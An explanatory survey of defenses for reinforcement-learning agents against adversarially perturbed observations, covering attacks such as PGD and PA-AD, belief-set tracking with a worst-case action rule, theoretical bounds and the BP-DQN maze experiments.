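# Belief tracking, denoising and detection as defenses against perturbed observations in reinforcement learning

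## Perturbed observations and the ways to defend against them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the environment is in some state. The agent chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observation into an action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. People have applied reinforcement learning to video games, robots and self-driving cars.

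A policy chooses actions based on the observations it receives, so someone who tampers with a camera, a GPS receiver or the link between a sensor and the computer can make a well-trained policy fail without changing the environment. Many defenses change how the policy learns. Others treat each observation as uncertain evidence about the environment's true state. They track which states are possible, denoise the observation before the policy uses it, or test whether someone has altered it.

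### Pong and the Q-function

In the Atari game Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down against a computer opponent. A game ends when one side has 21 points. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from -21 to 21. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical set-up, which shrinks the screen to 84 × 84 gray pixels, scales each pixel's brightness to between 0 and 1, and uses the resulting image as the state. The agent chooses one action for every four frames.

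Many agents for such games rest on a Q-function. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and playing on from there, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. The best possible Q-function, written Q*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E averages over possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained to make the two sides of this equation agree on transitions sampled from play. After training, the agent follows the greedy rule, taking the action with the highest Q-value at the state it observes.

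### The attack

Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that small changes to the screen could make Atari agents play badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the textbook model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the state-adversarial version, the environment is in the true state s, but the attacker shows the agent a perturbed observation s̃. The agent chooses its action as if s̃ were real. The environment then determines the reward and the next state from that action and s, not s̃. In Pong, for example, the attacker changes the pixels the agent sees but does not move the ball in the game.

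An attacker who could show anything at all would make the problem trivial, so the model sets a perturbation budget, ε. The perturbed observation must lie in the ε-ball of the true state:

B(s) = { s̃ : ‖s̃ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. An attack that keeps to such a limit is called norm-bounded. With 8-bit images, a limit of ε = 1/255 is one step of brightness, which a person would not notice.

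Zhang and colleagues trained a plain DQN that won every point in Pong, averaging a score of 21 over 50 episodes. Under attack at ε = 1/255, it lost every point and scored -21. Training an agent with half its frames under attack did not help. It still scored -21 when attacked, and its clean reward (the reward it earns when nobody attacks) fell to about 10.

Fragile neural networks partly explain why perturbed observations cause agents to fail. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates this weakness from another in the policy itself. The paper uses a small grid world in which the agent stores its values in a table, so there is no network and no approximation error. An attacker could still send the agent into a trap repeatedly just by misreporting its position by one cell. A smoother network cannot fix this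 weakness, because the agent's mistake is to trust its reported position.

### Finding the best attack

Suppose the agent's policy is fixed, and consider the attacker as the learner. The attacker observes the true state s, and its "action" is the choice of an s̃ from the ε-ball. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent has become part of the attacker's environment. If π(a | s̃) is the probability that the agent takes action a on observing s̃, and P gives the original probabilities of moving between states, the attacker faces these rules:

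P̃(s′ | s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a | s̃) · P(s′ | s, a)

R̃(s, s̃) = − Σₐ π(a | s̃) · R(s, a)

The attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is the strongest attack on the agent. An attacker can therefore search for this policy with off-the-shelf reinforcement learning, and needs only to watch the agent play. This assumes that the agent's policy uses only the current observation. If the agent has a memory, the attacker's state must also include the memory's contents, which makes the search harder.

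Learned attacks can do far more damage than noise of the same size. Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks on Ant, a simulated four-legged walking robot whose undefended agent earned about 5,690 points. Random noise within the size limit reduced the score to about 5,260. The strongest earlier attack cut the score to 268, and the agent almost stopped moving. Their learned attack lowered it to -872 because the agent walked the wrong way.

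Planning matters to an attacker because spoiling the agent's best action at every step may steer the agent away from the worst outcome. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a grid-world example in which the routes to the prize and the penalty pass through the same cell, and both leave it by moving right. An attacker who always disturbs the best action pushes the agent off this shared path and so keeps it from the penalty. An attacker who plans ahead would leave the agent alone at that cell and attack later.

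Three norm-bounded attacks recur in the experiments:

- **PGD**, or projected gradient descent, changes the observation in several small steps along a gradient and pulls it back into the ε-ball after each one. In the version that Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use, it looks for the s̃ that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state.
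- **MinBest** looks for the s̃ that makes the agent least likely to choose the action that is best at the true state. Like PGD, it treats each step separately.
- **PA-AD** plans ahead. Its inventors, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, are a different Sun and Zheng from the 2024 pair. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the agent's choice of action, and an "actor" then computes the pixel changes that push it that way.

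PA-AD's division of labor makes planning tractable on images. A direct learner would have to choose among images of 7,056 pixels, whereas the director only chooses a direction in the space of probabilities over at most 18 actions in an Atari game.

### Defenses built into the policy

The usual baselines are trained defenses. They change the policy's weights during training and add nothing at run time.

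- **SA-DQN**, from Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training objective when some observation in the ε-ball of a training state would displace the action that ranks first at that state.
- **RADIAL** comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), by Oikarinen and colleagues. It adds a second loss, computed from guaranteed bounds on how far the network's outputs can move under any perturbation within the budget. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) writes the total as a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this adversarial one.
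- **WocaR**, from Liang and colleagues in 2022, trains an extra network to estimate the worst reward the policy could earn under attack, and includes that estimate in the objective.
- **ATLA**, from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains the agent and a learned attacker in turns. Sun and Zheng consider it too expensive for large environments such as Atari games.
- **CAR-DQN**, from Li and colleagues, trains on the worst violation of the Bellman equation within the ε-ball, where a plain DQN trains on the average violation at the states it visits.

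These methods work against perturbations of one brightness step (ε = 1/255). In Li and colleagues' tests on Pong at that budget, SA-DQN, RADIAL, WocaR and CAR-DQN all kept the full 21 points under both PGD and MinBest. But at ε = 15/255, Sun and Zheng measured scores between -21 and -19 for SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR under all three attacks. They suspect that the bounds on the network's outputs become too loose to be useful at that size, and that a network cannot learn to prefer the same action across such a large ball.

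Zhang and colleagues proved that a state-adversarial problem may have no policy that is best from every starting state, at least among policies that use only the current observation. Guarding one state can mean giving up reward in another, which suggests a trade-off between robustness and reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reply that the states causing this problem are rare. They prove that if no perturbation within the budget changes which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust one, so there is no trade-off.

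The dispute is over whether that "if" holds. It is easy to accept for Pong at one brightness step, since the picture still shows the same ball in the same place, but harder for the maze that Sun and Zheng also use, where the state is a pair of coordinates and the attacker may shift each by up to half a unit. Near a wall or a bomb, a shift of half a unit can change which way the agent should go.

### What a perturbed observation still reveals

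The trained defenses above account for the ε-ball during training, but at run time most of them treat s̃ as the true state. The alternative is to use the ε-ball at run time too. Distance is symmetric, so if s̃ is within ε of s, then s is within ε of s̃. The exact true state remains unknown, but it must lie in the ε-ball around the observation. For example, if the budget is 15/255 and a pixel's observed brightness is 230/255, its true brightness is between 215/255 and 245/255.

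Knowledge of the game can further narrow the set of possible true screens. Sun and Zheng note that the Pong screen has a white bar whose brightness is always 236/255, so any image in the perturbation ball with a different value there cannot be a real Pong screen. The rules of movement also help, because the Pong ball cannot cross the court between two frames.

The standard model for reasoning about a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) define in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. In this model, the agent receives an observation x with probability O(x | s), where s is the true state. The function O is fixed. For example, a GPS receiver may be off by a few meters, but its errors do not depend on where they would most easily fool the driver. An agent that knows O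 can maintain a belief state, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as an approximate distribution over the true states. The agent updates this distribution after every action and observation.

An attacker breaks this arrangement by choosing the rule that produces s̃, possibly after studying the agent's policy. The agent does not know this rule at run time. Without O, it has no sound basis for saying that one state in the ε-ball is twice as likely as another, and the states that look most likely may be exactly the ones the attacker wants it to believe in. The agent can still rule out states outside the ball, which are impossible whatever the attacker does.

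Zhang and colleagues proved that the two problems coincide when the attacker's rule is fixed, since the agent then faces an ordinary partially observable problem. They tried this in their grid world by giving a standard solver the attacker's rule. It returned a policy with only eight internal memory states, which earned close to the full reward under an attack that had ruined the memoryless agent's performance. Remembering past observations is therefore useful. But the solver had the attacker's rule in advance, and such solvers can handle only environments much smaller than those of modern deep reinforcement learning.

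### Tracking, cleaning and detecting

Three kinds of defense build on this idea. Tracking keeps a belief set, the true states still consistent with the agent's observations and actions so far, and chooses an action that works acceptably in every state in the set. Cleaning, or purification, replaces the observation with one produced by a generative model that has learned what real states look like, often a diffusion model, which learns to remove added noise step by step. Detection tests each observation and flags those that an attacker has probably altered, but the agent still needs a way to choose an action after a flag. Designers can combine these defenses and also change how the policy is trained. A realistic false scene, such as a road with a pedestrian erased, is harder for all of them to handle than pixel noise.

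Most of the experiments share a few assumptions, which Sun and Zheng set out. The attacker sees the true state, knows the environment and the agent's policy, and may alter every observation, which makes the test harder for the defender. The other assumptions favor the defender. The agent trains in a clean environment, with access to true states and untampered rewards. It also knows ε or has a fair estimate of it, although Sun and Zheng's diffusion-based defense doesn't need one. This last assumption is crucial for a defense that relies on the ε-ball. If the attacker's real budget is larger than the agent supposes, the true state can lie outside the ball, and the agent will then rule it out.

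## Tracking the possible true states and choosing for the worst case

From a single perturbed observation, an agent can infer only that the true state lies in an ε-ball around it. A sequence of observations can rule out some of those states, because the agent remembers its own actions and knows how the environment responds to them. Sun and Zheng use this knowledge to maintain a belief set, the set of states that are still possible, and choose the action whose worst-case value over that set is highest. In a small environment with known rules, an agent can compute both the set and the action exactly. Larger environments need a learned approximation of the set, which has fewer guarantees.

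### Updating the belief set

Write Mₜ for the belief set at step t, s̃ₜ for the observation, aₜ for the action, and B(s̃ₜ) for the ε-ball around the observation. The method runs as follows:

1. After the first observation, the belief set is the ε-ball around it: M₀ = B(s̃₀).
2. The agent chooses an action aₜ by the maximin rule.
3. It moves every candidate through the environment's dynamics. The result holds every state that some candidate could reach under that action: M′ₜ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, aₜ) > 0 for some s in Mₜ }.
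4. When the next observation arrives, the agent keeps the candidates within ε of it, so that Mₜ₊₁ = M′ₜ ∩ B(s̃ₜ₊₁), and returns to step 2.

The update checks only whether a transition is possible, so the belief set contains no probabilities. The basic version of the algorithm checks every state of the environment against every candidate, which is fast on a small grid but infeasible for 84 × 84 screens.

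If ε correctly bounds the perturbation, the agent never discards the true state. The first true state is in M₀ because the attacker had to show an observation within ε of it. If sₜ is in Mₜ, then sₜ₊₁ is in M′ₜ, because the environment moved there from sₜ, and in B(s̃ₜ₊₁), because the attacker is still limited to ε. The true state is therefore in the intersection of the two sets. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give a version of this argument and call a set that always contains the true state sound.

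If the agent assumes too small a budget, its set of possible states can exclude the true one. For example, an agent in a corridor of numbered cells believes that the attacker can misreport its position by at most one cell, but the attacker can misreport it by two. In cell 3 the agent sees 5 and forms the set {4, 5, 6}, which excludes the true cell. It moves right, into cell 4, and sees 6. The moved set and the new ε-ball are both {5, 6, 7}, so the agent detects no inconsistency. In an open corridor the true cell can never return to the set, because the update only moves or removes candidates. The agent then chooses actions for the worst case over a set that doesn't contain its true position.

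If the attacker had shown cell 3 at the second step, the ε-ball would have been {2, 3, 4}, which shares no cell with {5, 6, 7}, so the set of possible states would have been empty. An empty set proves that the agent has the wrong ε or the wrong dynamics, but not which. When this happens, the agent built by Venkatesh and colleagues applies the greedy rule to the observed state, so it trusts the latest observation even though that observation contradicts the earlier ones. The set was never empty in their logs, where the attacker kept to the assumed budget.

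### The maximin rule

With the belief set in hand, the agent chooses

aₜ = argmax over a of [ min over m in Mₜ of Q(m, a) ]

For each action, the agent finds the action's lowest Q-value across the candidate states in Mₜ. It then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. An agent without memory can apply the same rule to the current ε-ball B(s̃ₜ) instead of Mₜ. Sun and Zheng analyze this version mathematically.

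They mention that an agent could instead use the average or the best value over the ball, for a different balance between robustness and reward. But an average treats the candidate states as equally likely. Suppose an action is worth 5, 4 and -2 in the three candidate states, and a cautious alternative is worth 2 in all of them. An averaging agent takes the first action because its average is about 2.3. An attacker can arrange for the agent to see this ambiguous observation every time it is really in the third state, where that action is worth -2.

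### A worked example

In the corridor example, this time with a true budget of one cell, the agent starts in cell 3 and the attacker shows it cell 4, so the belief set is {3, 4, 5}. The agent moves right, which puts it in cell 4 and shifts the belief set to {4, 5, 6}. It must now choose between a safe action and a fast one. The safe action is worth 2 in every cell, while the fast action is worth -10, 4, 5, 4 and -10 in cells 2 to 6, respectively.

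| Cell shown | Candidates without memory | Worst fast value | Choice | Candidates with memory | Worst fast value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | {2, 3, 4} | -10 | safe | {4} | 5 | fast |
| 4 | {3, 4, 5} | 4 | fast | {4, 5} | 4 | fast |
| 5 | {4, 5, 6} | -10 | safe | {4, 5, 6} | -10 | safe |

Memory changes the agent's choice only when the attacker shows cell 3. The memoryless agent cannot rule out cell 2, so it takes the safe action and gets a reward of 2. The agent with memory knows that it could not have reached cell 2 or 3, so it takes the fast action and gets 5. A competent attacker would therefore show cell 5, which limits both agents to a reward of 2.

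The attacker's errors explain the pattern. Its first report was one cell too high. A report of cell 3 is one cell too low, and only one true position fits both errors. A report of cell 5 repeats the first error and tells the agent nothing new. Call the error at each step the reported cell minus the true cell. As long as movement is certain and the ends of the corridor are far away, the number of candidates left is

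2ε + 1 − (largest error so far − smallest error so far)

Memory helps the agent narrow the set of possible true states when the attacker's errors vary. If the attacker always shifts the observation by the same amount, the set stays at its full width however long the agent walks. The same happens if the attacker never shifts the observation, because the error is then constant at zero.

Venkatesh and colleagues measured this on a 5 × 5 grid with a gold cell, a bomb cell and an attacker who could report any adjacent cell. When the agent chose its action, the set contained an average of 3.64 cells without an attack and 2.53 under attack. The narrower set under attack fits the formula, because a learned attacker varies its false reports to do damage. The wider set hurt the agent's performance when nobody was attacking. In that condition, 69.7% of episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, which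 Venkatesh and colleagues attribute to the agent being too cautious to pass cells near the bomb.

The greedy rule would have done better in the corridor. It picks the fast action on seeing cell 3, 4 or 5, and earns a reward of 5 each time. But an agent could also start in cell 5, see cell 4, move right into cell 6 and see cell 5. Its observations and action would match those of an agent that is really in cell 4, so any fixed rule must treat the two alike. The greedy rule earns 5 in cell 4 but -10 in cell 6, while the maximin rule earns 2 in both.

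Two changes to the example make memory less useful. If a move to the right sometimes fails, the moved set grows from {4, 5, 6} to {3, 4, 5, 6}, and a report of cell 3 then leaves {3, 4} instead of only cell 4. The moved set includes every cell the agent could have reached with nonzero probability, however small. Overestimating ε also widens the set. If the agent assumes a budget of two cells, its set still always contains the true state, but when it sees cell 4 its candidates are {3, 4, 5, 6}, and it chooses safe instead of fast.

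### Why no policy need be best everywhere

Sun and Zheng model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent first commits to a policy and the attacker, having seen it, chooses the most damaging perturbations. An ideal policy would do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, with each policy facing its own worst attacker. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a policy does not always exist among stationary policies, which use only the current observation and do not change over time.

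Their proof uses three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. Moving on from the first state gives a reward of 1, as does staying in the second or third, and all other actions give 0. The attacker can show the agent any of the three states at any time, so the observation provides no information about the true state. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

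| Policy, under the worst attack | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A policy can earn 100 from state 2 only if it always stays, whatever it observes, because the attacker would exploit any observation that might make it move. That policy earns nothing from state 1, where tossing a coin earns 50, so no policy can be best from both states.

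The ring example also shows a limit of the maximin rule. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always as good as the best random one. Here, six of the eight deterministic policies earn no reward under attack, and the other two guarantee less than choosing between the actions by coin flip. Sun and Zheng's rule always picks a single action. Even with memory, it would have to stay forever or move forever, because neither action ever narrows the set of three possible states.

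An optimal policy does exist for a weaker goal, which is to maximize the average of the worst-case values over the starting states, weighted by their known probabilities. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that some stationary policy achieves this maximum whenever there are finitely many states and actions. The maximum is attained because the worst-case value changes continuously with the policy's action probabilities, and the set of possible probabilities is closed and bounded. In the ring, with each start equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and beats the coin. Han and colleagues proved the theorem for teams of agents, which includes the case of a single agent. Sun and Zheng credit the result to a paper by the same group, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He,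 Han and colleagues, 2023), but the theorem they describe matches the one in the 2022 paper in both its number and its content.

Each known starting state has a best policy, though that policy may differ from state to state. Sun and Zheng therefore aim for an approximate equilibrium, which they define as a policy whose value from every starting state is within some constant of the best value achievable from that state.

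### Why training may not settle

The Q-function needs training too, and Sun and Zheng build a simulated attacker into the training. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) toward the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After a step from s to s′, the pessimistic version instead moves it toward

R(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, π(s̃′))

Here π is the maximin rule without memory, and s̃′ is the observation within ε of s′ that makes this rule choose the action with the lowest Q-value at s′. The values therefore account for the agent's future mistakes under attack.

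The ordinary update converges because it is a contraction. If the exact Bellman update is applied once to two different tables of Q-values, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore make both tables converge to Q*. The pessimistic update is also a contraction if the agent's and attacker's policies stay fixed. In training, however, both policies change with the Q-values, and Sun and Zheng give a counterexample to contraction in that case.

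It has three states and three actions. Every action in every state leads to state 2, and the ε-ball around any state contains all three. Two tables of Q-values are as follows:

| Action | First table: states 1, 2, 3 | Second table: states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 12, 11, 3 | 4, 2, -2 |
| a₂ | 12, 10, 2 | 4, 0, -1 |
| a₃ | 12, 8, 1 | 4, 1, -3 |

The largest gap between the tables is 10, for action a₂ in state 2. In both tables, every action has its lowest value in state 3. These lowest values are 3, 2 and 1 in the first table and -2, -1 and -3 in the second, so an agent with the first table chooses a₁ and an agent with the second chooses a₂. The next state is always state 2, where a₁ is worth 11 in the first table and a₂ is worth 0 in the second. The rewards are the same for both tables and cancel, so the gap after the update is 11γ. This is more than 10 for any γ above 10/11, such as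 10.89 at γ = 0.99.

The ordinary update would have compared the best actions in state 2, worth 11 and 2, and shrunk the gap to 9γ. The pessimistic update fails to shrink it because it picks the action based on state 3 but takes that action's value from state 2. A small change in state 3 can therefore switch the agent to an action with a very different value in state 2.

Without the contraction, the usual proof of convergence no longer applies, but a particular run may still converge. The example compares two tables after one update, so it does not show that training diverges.

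### How much the maximin rule can lose

Although the Q-values may keep shifting, Sun and Zheng proved that they cannot shift arbitrarily far from Q*. The proof concerns a version of the algorithm that updates every state and action in each round n and uses the ε-ball without memory. If Qπₙ is the value of following round n's maximin policy under the simulated attack, then in the long run

‖Q* − Qπₙ‖∞ ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · Δ

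Δ = 2εγ · ( l_r + l_p · |S| · R_max/(1 − γ) )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **Q\*** is the best possible value with no attacker, so the left-hand side is the largest loss, over all states and actions, compared with optimal play in a clean environment.
- **l_r** limits how fast the reward can change from one state to a nearby one: |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| is at most l_r times the distance between s₁ and s₂.
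- **l_p** limits in the same way how fast the probability of reaching any particular next state can change.
- **|S|** is the number of states.
- **R_max** is the largest reward, and R_max/(1 − γ) is therefore the most an agent could ever collect. The proof needs R_max to limit the size of penalties as well.

The proof assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change gradually between states, which means Q-values do too, by at most L = l_r + l_p|S|R_max/(1 − γ) per unit of distance. In one update, the attacker's observation lies within ε of the true next state, and the worst state the agent imagines lies within ε of that observation. The imagined state is therefore at most 2ε from the true one, and planning for it instead changes the Q-value by at most 2εL. Multiplying this bound by the discount factor γ gives Δ, the most that one pessimistic update can differ from an ordinary one.

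Each round multiplies the old distance from Q* by γ and adds at most Δ, so the distance is eventually bounded by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ), even if the Q-values never converge. Translating the error in the Q-values into lost reward for the resulting policy introduces another factor of 1/(1 − γ), and combining the terms gives the stated bound.

The bound is very loose. The factor in front of Δ is 6 at γ = 0.5, 190 at 0.9, and 19,900 at 0.99. With rewards between 0 and R_max, no policy can lose more than 100 R_max at γ = 0.99, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below about half a percent of R_max. In a corridor of ten cells with deterministic movement and a perturbation budget of one cell, a shift of one cell changes a transition probability from 1 to 0, so l_p is 1 and Δ is at least 1,980 R_max. The bound on the loss is then more than 39 million R_max, about 394,000 times the largest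 possible loss. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 bound for policies that change little under perturbation has a similar factor. It multiplies the largest reward and the largest change in action probabilities by 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²), which is 19,802 at γ = 0.99.

The bound also doesn't favor the maximin rule over the greedy rule. A greedy agent picks the best action at the observed state, which lies within ε of the true one. Each Q-value differs by at most εL between the two states, so the agent can overvalue the action it picks by at most εL and undervalue the best action by at most εL. It therefore also loses at most 2εL in one step, and the rest of the proof is the same. Caution matters most where values drop sharply between neighboring states, as the fast action's value does between cells 5 and 6, but those drops also make L large and the bound uninformative. The theorem does establish that the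 loss shrinks in proportion to ε in a smooth environment, but the case for the maximin rule has to come from experiments.

The theorem also does not account for the belief set. A smaller set that still contains the true state cannot lower the worst value the agent plans for, so the one-step argument still holds. But the rest of the proof relies on the policy being a function of the current observation, and an agent with a belief set may act differently on the same observation at different times.

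### What an optimal defense would require

Problems with hidden states typically need policies that depend on the whole history, as Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied the best such policy and how hard it is to find. They let the attacker alter observations, actions, rewards or the environment's state, and they model the contest as a turn-based game that the agent only partly observes. If the attacker wants only to minimize the agent's reward, an optimal defense is the agent's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. In general, both strategies depend on history.

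An attacker facing a fixed policy can compute an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. But McMahan and colleagues proved that computing even an approximately optimal defense is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every problem unless P = NP. This holds even if the attacker and the agent can use only the current observation.

Their proof turns any partially observable problem in which each true state s produces a fixed observation o(s) into a defense problem. It lets the attacker show the agent only o(s) in state s, so the attacker has no choices and the best defense is the best solution to the original problem. Computer scientists already knew that partially observable problems of this kind are NP-hard to solve, even approximately. Finding the best defense is therefore hard even when the agent knows exactly what the attacker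 will show it in each state.

If the attacker cannot alter observations, the agent can compute its best defense in polynomial time. Because it sees the true state, it can work backward from the last step, finding the attacker's best reply to each action and then its own best action. McMahan and colleagues demonstrate a defense on a 10 × 10 grid with lava cells, where the attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions near opposite corners. The ordinary best route passes through one of these regions and earns 3 without an attack. False observations there lead the agent into the lava and cut its value to -100. The defended agent walks between the two regions and still earns 3 against the strongest attack.

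NP-hardness describes the worst case, so small problems may still be easy. Applying the maximin rule to the belief set avoids the hard computation but gives up optimality. The rule scores each action by its lowest Q-value across the candidate states. Because each Q-value is defined for a single state rather than a set of states, the score doesn't reflect how much an action would reduce the agent's uncertainty.

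Suppose the corridor ends in a wall just beyond cell 6, and the agent's belief set is {4, 5, 6}. One step to the right leaves {5, 6}, since an agent already in cell 6 stays there. A second step leaves {6}, whatever the attacker shows. Two steps back then put the agent in cell 4 for certain, where the fast action is worth 5. This detour beats taking the safe action for 2 if the four steps reduce the return by less than the gain of 3. An optimal history-dependent policy would make this comparison, but the maximin rule doesn't account for what the agent would learn at the wall.

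## Learned beliefs and the source of their robustness

In large environments, the exact belief set is too big to store. On an 84 × 84 Atari screen with a budget of one brightness step, each of the 7,056 pixels has up to three possible true values, so the ε-ball around a single observation holds up to 3^7,056 images. With continuous coordinates, the ball contains infinitely many points, and the agent must intersect irregular regions at every step. Sun and Zheng replace the exact set with a learned one in belief-enriched pessimistic DQN (BP-DQN), which keeps the maximin rule but applies it to 30 guesses from a neural network. They designed it for environments with a few coordinates and think it still needs too much computation for Atari screens.

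### From an exact set to thirty guesses

A particle filter is a standard tool for tracking something hidden, such as a robot's position. It keeps a limited number of weighted guesses, called particles. Ma, Karkus and colleagues (2019), in *Particle Filter Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined this idea with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Each of their particles is a version of that memory, and the network learns from data how to update it:

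1. A learned function moves each particle forward and adds random noise.
2. Another learned function raises or lowers the particle's weight according to how well it fits the latest input.
3. The network draws a fresh set of particles, picking heavy ones more often.
4. An output function turns the particles into a prediction.

Ma and colleagues predict from the weighted average of the particles, whereas Sun and Zheng apply the output function to each of 30 particles separately and use the 30 predicted states as the belief set. They first train this network on 30 trajectories in which both the agent and the attacker behave randomly. They then initialize BP-DQN's Q-function as a copy of a plain DQN's and train it for another million frames against a simulated PGD attacker. BP-DQN uses the maximin rule both to choose actions and to compute the learning target, R + γ · max over a′ of min over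 m of Q(m, a′).

The learned set is not guaranteed to contain the true state. Ma and colleagues train their network to make the average prediction accurate and to give the correct answer a high probability, but neither goal requires the particles to cover every possible state. Sun and Zheng's training data come from a random attacker, so a state that is rare in the data may be the one a purposeful attacker exploits. In the corridor example, the exact set {4, 5, 6} made the agent choose the safe action, because the fast one is worth -10 in cell 6. If all 30 particles fall in cells 4 and 5, the maximin rule chooses the fast action, and an agent in cell 6 gets -10.

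Sampling from the possible states can therefore make the agent too optimistic. An older defense, CARRL, errs toward pessimism. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) add the maximin rule to an already trained DQN, using a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over the whole ε-ball. To compute the bound, CARRL passes the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. Where a unit could be either on or off, it encloses the unit's response between two straight lines. The bound covers every state in the ball but can lie well below the true worst value, and CARRL doesn't use past observations to shrink the ball. In the collision-avoidance tests of *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a larger ε made the CARRL agent stay farther from an obstacle.

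BP-DQN's pseudocode departs from the exact method in another way. During training, the agent discards predictions outside the ε-ball around the current observation. The test-time version omits this step, and after the first move the agent chooses each action from predictions made before the latest observation arrived. If the code Sun and Zheng ran follows the pseudocode, a false observation can influence the agent only from the next step onward. That would weaken attacks such as PGD, which choose each perturbation for its immediate effect.

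### The maze test

Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN in a 10 × 10 maze with gold and a bomb. The agent moves half a unit at a time in one of eight directions. It loses 1 point per step, gains 200 for the gold and loses 50 for the bomb. An episode ends after at most 100 steps, so an agent that finds neither scores -100. Each figure below is an average over 10 episodes.

| Agent | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.5 | MinBest, ε = 0.5 | PA-AD, ε = 0.5 |
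|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 156.5 | -53 | 98.2 | -35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | -100 | -100 | -67.8 |
| WocaR | -63 | -63.2 | -63.2 | -63.2 |
| RADIAL | -100 | -96.1 | -100 | -100 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177.2 |

BP-DQN's lead over plain DQN under PGD and PA-AD is larger than noise across ten episodes would explain. Its lead under MinBest could be noise, since the standard deviations there are 114 and 137. BP-DQN also seems to do better under PGD than without an attack, but the difference is within the noise, and the no-attack score comes from a policy trained for ε = 0.1.

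The trained defenses are poor comparisons here. RADIAL scored -100 and WocaR -63 without any attack, so neither had learned the maze. BP-DQN's advantage over them is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a trained defense that could find the gold.

Sun and Zheng also removed parts of BP-DQN and repeated the PGD test at ε = 0.5. In the "maximin only" version, they kept BP-DQN's Q-function but replaced its 30 predictions with random samples from the ε-ball. The score fell from 176 to -71, so the maximin rule was not useful without the history. In the "belief only" version, a plain DQN acted on a single predicted state and scored 46.

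The "belief only" agent differs from BP-DQN in its Q-function, its action rule and the number of states it considers, so the test can't show whether BP-DQN's robustness comes from pessimistic learning or pessimistic acting. A plain DQN that applied the maximin rule to the 30 predictions would have helped to separate the two effects, but Sun and Zheng did not include one.

BP-DQN's scores drop sharply when its policy learns in an environment already under attack. At the end of their appendix, Sun and Zheng describe training it against a PGD attacker with a budget of 0.1. The belief network still learned from 30 clean trajectories, but the policy learned from the average of the predicted states instead of the true state.

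| Test condition | Clean training | Training under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 163 | 102 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 165 | 101.5 |
| PGD, ε = 0.5 | 176 | 56 |
| PA-AD, ε = 0.5 | 177.2 | 13.1 |

Sun and Zheng call the loss small, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The smaller training budget may explain part of the drop at ε = 0.5, but the agent also lost about 60 points at ε = 0.1 and with no attack.

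### Pessimism in learning and pessimism in acting

Venkatesh and colleagues tried to separate the two uses of the maximin rule. If pessimistic learning alone produced a robust Q-function, an agent could drop the belief set after training and act as quickly as a plain DQN.

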